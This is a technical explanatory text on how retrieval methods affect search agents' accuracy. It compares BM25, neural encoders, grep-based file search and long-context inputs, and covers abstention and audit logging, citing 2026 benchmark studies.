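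### Letting the model search again

A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. It can split a question into parts, or find a name in one document and search for that name next, which helps with questions that need several passages. It can also reword a query, which may find what the first one missed.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the retriever's quality still matters when an agent can keep trying. They gave the same agents the same documents and changed only the retriever.

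| Agent | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3 Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

GPT-5 searched more than 20 times per question with either retriever, but its accuracy was still 14 points higher with the better one. The share of its citations that pointed to documents with evidence also rose, from 72% to 83%. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of its errors when searching came from evidence it hadn't found.

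The retriever clearly mattered, but BM25's poor results were partly due to its settings. Meng and colleagues found that its standard correction for document length was too weak for these web pages. With gpt-oss-20b as the agent, settings other researchers had chosen for a different collection raised BM25's accuracy from 25.9% to 44.3%, slightly above the Qwen3 encoder's 42.1%. Indexing only the first 512 word pieces of each document raised it to 51.3%.

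On short passages, where length matters less, BM25 led by a wide margin, partly because agents write queries that suit keyword search. For a question about a football match, gpt-oss-20b searched for "90+7" in quotation marks with the words "attendance 61700". Many encoders are trained on ordinary questions instead. When Meng and colleagues had a model turn the agent's queries into full questions, the neural retrievers improved significantly.

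*SAGE* (2026) also reports that BM25 consistently beat vector retrievers built on language models. It adds that stronger agents depend less on the retriever, but this is true only in relative terms. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the Qwen3 encoder tripled a weak agent's accuracy, from 3.5% to 10.4%, and raised GPT-5's by a quarter, but GPT-5 gained twice as many percentage points.

### Why trying again doesn't make up for a weak search

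When a research agent searches repeatedly, its new queries often return documents it has already retrieved. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 recorded runs of such an agent, in which each search returned ten documents. An average of 7.6 were new in the second search, but only 3.9 were new from the eighth search onward. The agent reworded its queries, but they remained similar.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave six agents the same retriever. The most accurate, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with a median of 14 searches. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. Successful runs usually found their evidence early and stopped soon after, while unsuccessful ones kept searching without finding the missing evidence. On the same question, agents that retrieved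 a document containing the answer were usually right, and agents that didn't were almost never right.

For five of the six agents, more than half of the failures occurred in runs that never retrieved a document containing the answer. In the remaining failures, the answer was in the results, so better search alone wouldn't have prevented them.

*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) studies a different task, finding papers that could inspire new research. It reports that the retriever's top 100 results contained 70% of the relevant papers, and that the agents found almost none of the other 30%.

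What the agent receives from each search also matters. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) first retrieves 300 long passages with single vectors, then reranks them with the ColBERT formula. It uses the same word-by-word scores to find the best-matching part of each passage and gives the agent only that snippet. The agent can request the surrounding text, and the system replaces snippets it has already shown with short references.

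With one agent on BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy was 4.6% without search, 62.6% with vector search alone, 70.8% with reranking and snippets, and 80.1% with the full system. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of better ranking from that of shorter text. The method also worked on a collection of 553 million documents, where GPT-5.4 reached 68.4%, compared with 56.1% for the better of two rival systems. That test had only 57 questions, so the lead is seven answers.

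A log of the agent's repeated searches shows which leads it followed, and each snippet still comes from an identifiable document. But the final answer may draw on dozens of results, and Onweller and colleagues found that citations became less reliable as research agents made more searches.

### Searching files without vectors

Some agents need no retriever. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents search the documents with ordinary command-line tools such as grep, which finds every line that contains a given string or pattern. The agent can require two words on the same line, view the text around a match, or write a small program to filter the results.

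With Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 69.0% with the Qwen3 encoder to 80.0% with file search, and the cost of the whole test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. These differences may not be due to the search method alone, because the file-search agent ran inside Claude Code, a more sophisticated program than the one used for vector search.

A simpler agent, built on the small model GPT-5.4 nano, helps show why file search improves accuracy. On 100 questions, its accuracy was 73% with file search and 45% with vector search, even though it encountered only 28% of the documents containing the answer with file search, compared with 57% with vector search. With file search, it usually found at least one useful document and then searched inside it for the exact detail. Even when limited to grep and reading files, it reached 61% accuracy with about as many tool calls as the vector-search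 agent. Much of the gain therefore comes from using documents better rather than finding more of them. The lower coverage would be a serious drawback for a question that needs a complete list, such as every court that has ruled on a clause.

File search also becomes less practical as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the corpus to 200,000 documents, the Claude agent needed 87 tool calls per question instead of 39, and its accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. Grep also can't find an idea if the agent doesn't guess its wording. In the *ScholarCatalyst* test, an agent that wrote its own search commands kept only 8% of the relevant papers that the retriever ranked in its top 100.

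*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories. When the results went straight into the model's input, grep did better than vector search with all ten combinations of model and agent program. When the results went into a file that the model had to open, vector search did better with five of the ten.

These results are less decisive than they look. One of the agent programs started each run with 15 results from vector search, apparently even when the agent could use only grep afterwards. With Claude Opus 4.6, that program did better with grep in the first experiment (93.1% against 83.6%) but better with vectors in a second experiment on the same full histories (92.2% against 89.7%). Sen and colleagues also note that their questions often depend on exact dates and phrases, which favours grep, and they don't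 claim that grep is better in general.

File search is the easiest method to audit, because anyone can repeat the command on the same files and get the same lines.

### Putting everything into the input

If the documents are few enough, a system can skip the search and give the generator all of them. The generator then has every passage it might need, even for questions that depend on the whole collection, such as whether any contract contains a certain clause.

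Zahn and Chana tested putting simple facts about drugs directly in a model's input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked up every requested fact correctly with up to 7,000 facts in its input, about 195,000 tokens, even when many were almost identical. GPT-4o failed completely at 3,000 facts. On questions that required combining facts, only 31.6% of answers were correct with the long input, so having all the text available doesn't prevent errors of reading and reasoning.

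At 8,000 facts, the input exceeded Claude's limit. To save space, Zahn and Chana then had the model summarise 2,000 facts to about a thirty-seventh of their length. It could no longer answer 60% of the questions, though its replies acknowledged this each time instead of giving an invented answer. They are promoting a database of individual facts with exact lookup as an alternative, and they put its cost at $0.002 per question, compared with $0.57 for an input of 7,000 facts.

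An input of a million word pieces holds about 750,000 words, enough for a set of contracts or a few long manuals. DPR's Wikipedia passages contain about 2.7 billion word pieces, enough to fill about 2,700 such inputs. Long inputs also make answers harder to trace, because a record showing that the generator received everything doesn't narrow down where an answer came from. The reader therefore depends on citations to exact places in the text.

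### Limiting the harm when the search fails

A system can also check whether its passages are sufficient before it answers. Joren and colleagues combined such a check with the model's confidence to decide when to refuse, which modestly raised the share of correct answers among those given. How many correct answers are lost by refusing depends on the questions. Strong models often answered Joren and colleagues' questions correctly from insufficient passages, but on BrowseComp-Plus, agents that missed the evidence were almost never right, so refusing would have lost very few correct answers.

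Some models can judge when to abstain much better than others. Chen and colleagues asked each agent to state its confidence and measured how far that differed from its accuracy. With the Qwen3 encoder, the error was 9% for GPT-5 but 55% for GPT-4.1. A rule such as "answer only if you are 75% sure" could work reasonably well with GPT-5 but would let through many of GPT-4.1's mistakes. Better retrieval reduced this error for most agents, but o3's rose from 13% to 17%.

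A product could also show the passages that ranked just below the cut-off, since they may contain evidence that the top results miss. The Qwen3 encoder's top 100 passages contained more than three times as much of the evidence as its top five. A lawyer who scans the titles and dates of the next twenty decisions might notice the one that overruled the cited case. This would mostly help professionals who have a duty to check, since most readers rarely check even the sources an answer cites.

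To make an answer auditable, a system has to save more than its list of sources. A useful log contains the user's question, every query the system wrote, the versions of the index, encoder and generator, the rank and score of each candidate, and the exact text the generator received. The index version matters because replacing the index can change the answer. A developer can also use the saved text to test which passages the answer depended on.

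Liu and Zhu compared the logs of 4,980 runs with lists of the documents that contained the answers, which let them separate failures of search from failures to use what the search had found. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were almost equally accurate, but most of DeepSeek's failures were failures of search, while slightly more than half of Kimi's occurred after it had found a document with the answer. Magesh and colleagues had no such logs for the legal products, so they couldn't always make this distinction.

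Outside a test, nobody has a complete list of the right documents. But if a lawyer later finds a court decision that the answer should have mentioned, the log and a saved copy of the index can show whether the search ranked it 21st or 20,000th. A rank of 21st suggests retrieving more passages or adding a reranker, while a rank of 20,000th means a different kind of search is needed. These records take up storage, and the questions in them may be confidential, so a hospital or law firm also has to decide who may read the log and how long to keep it.
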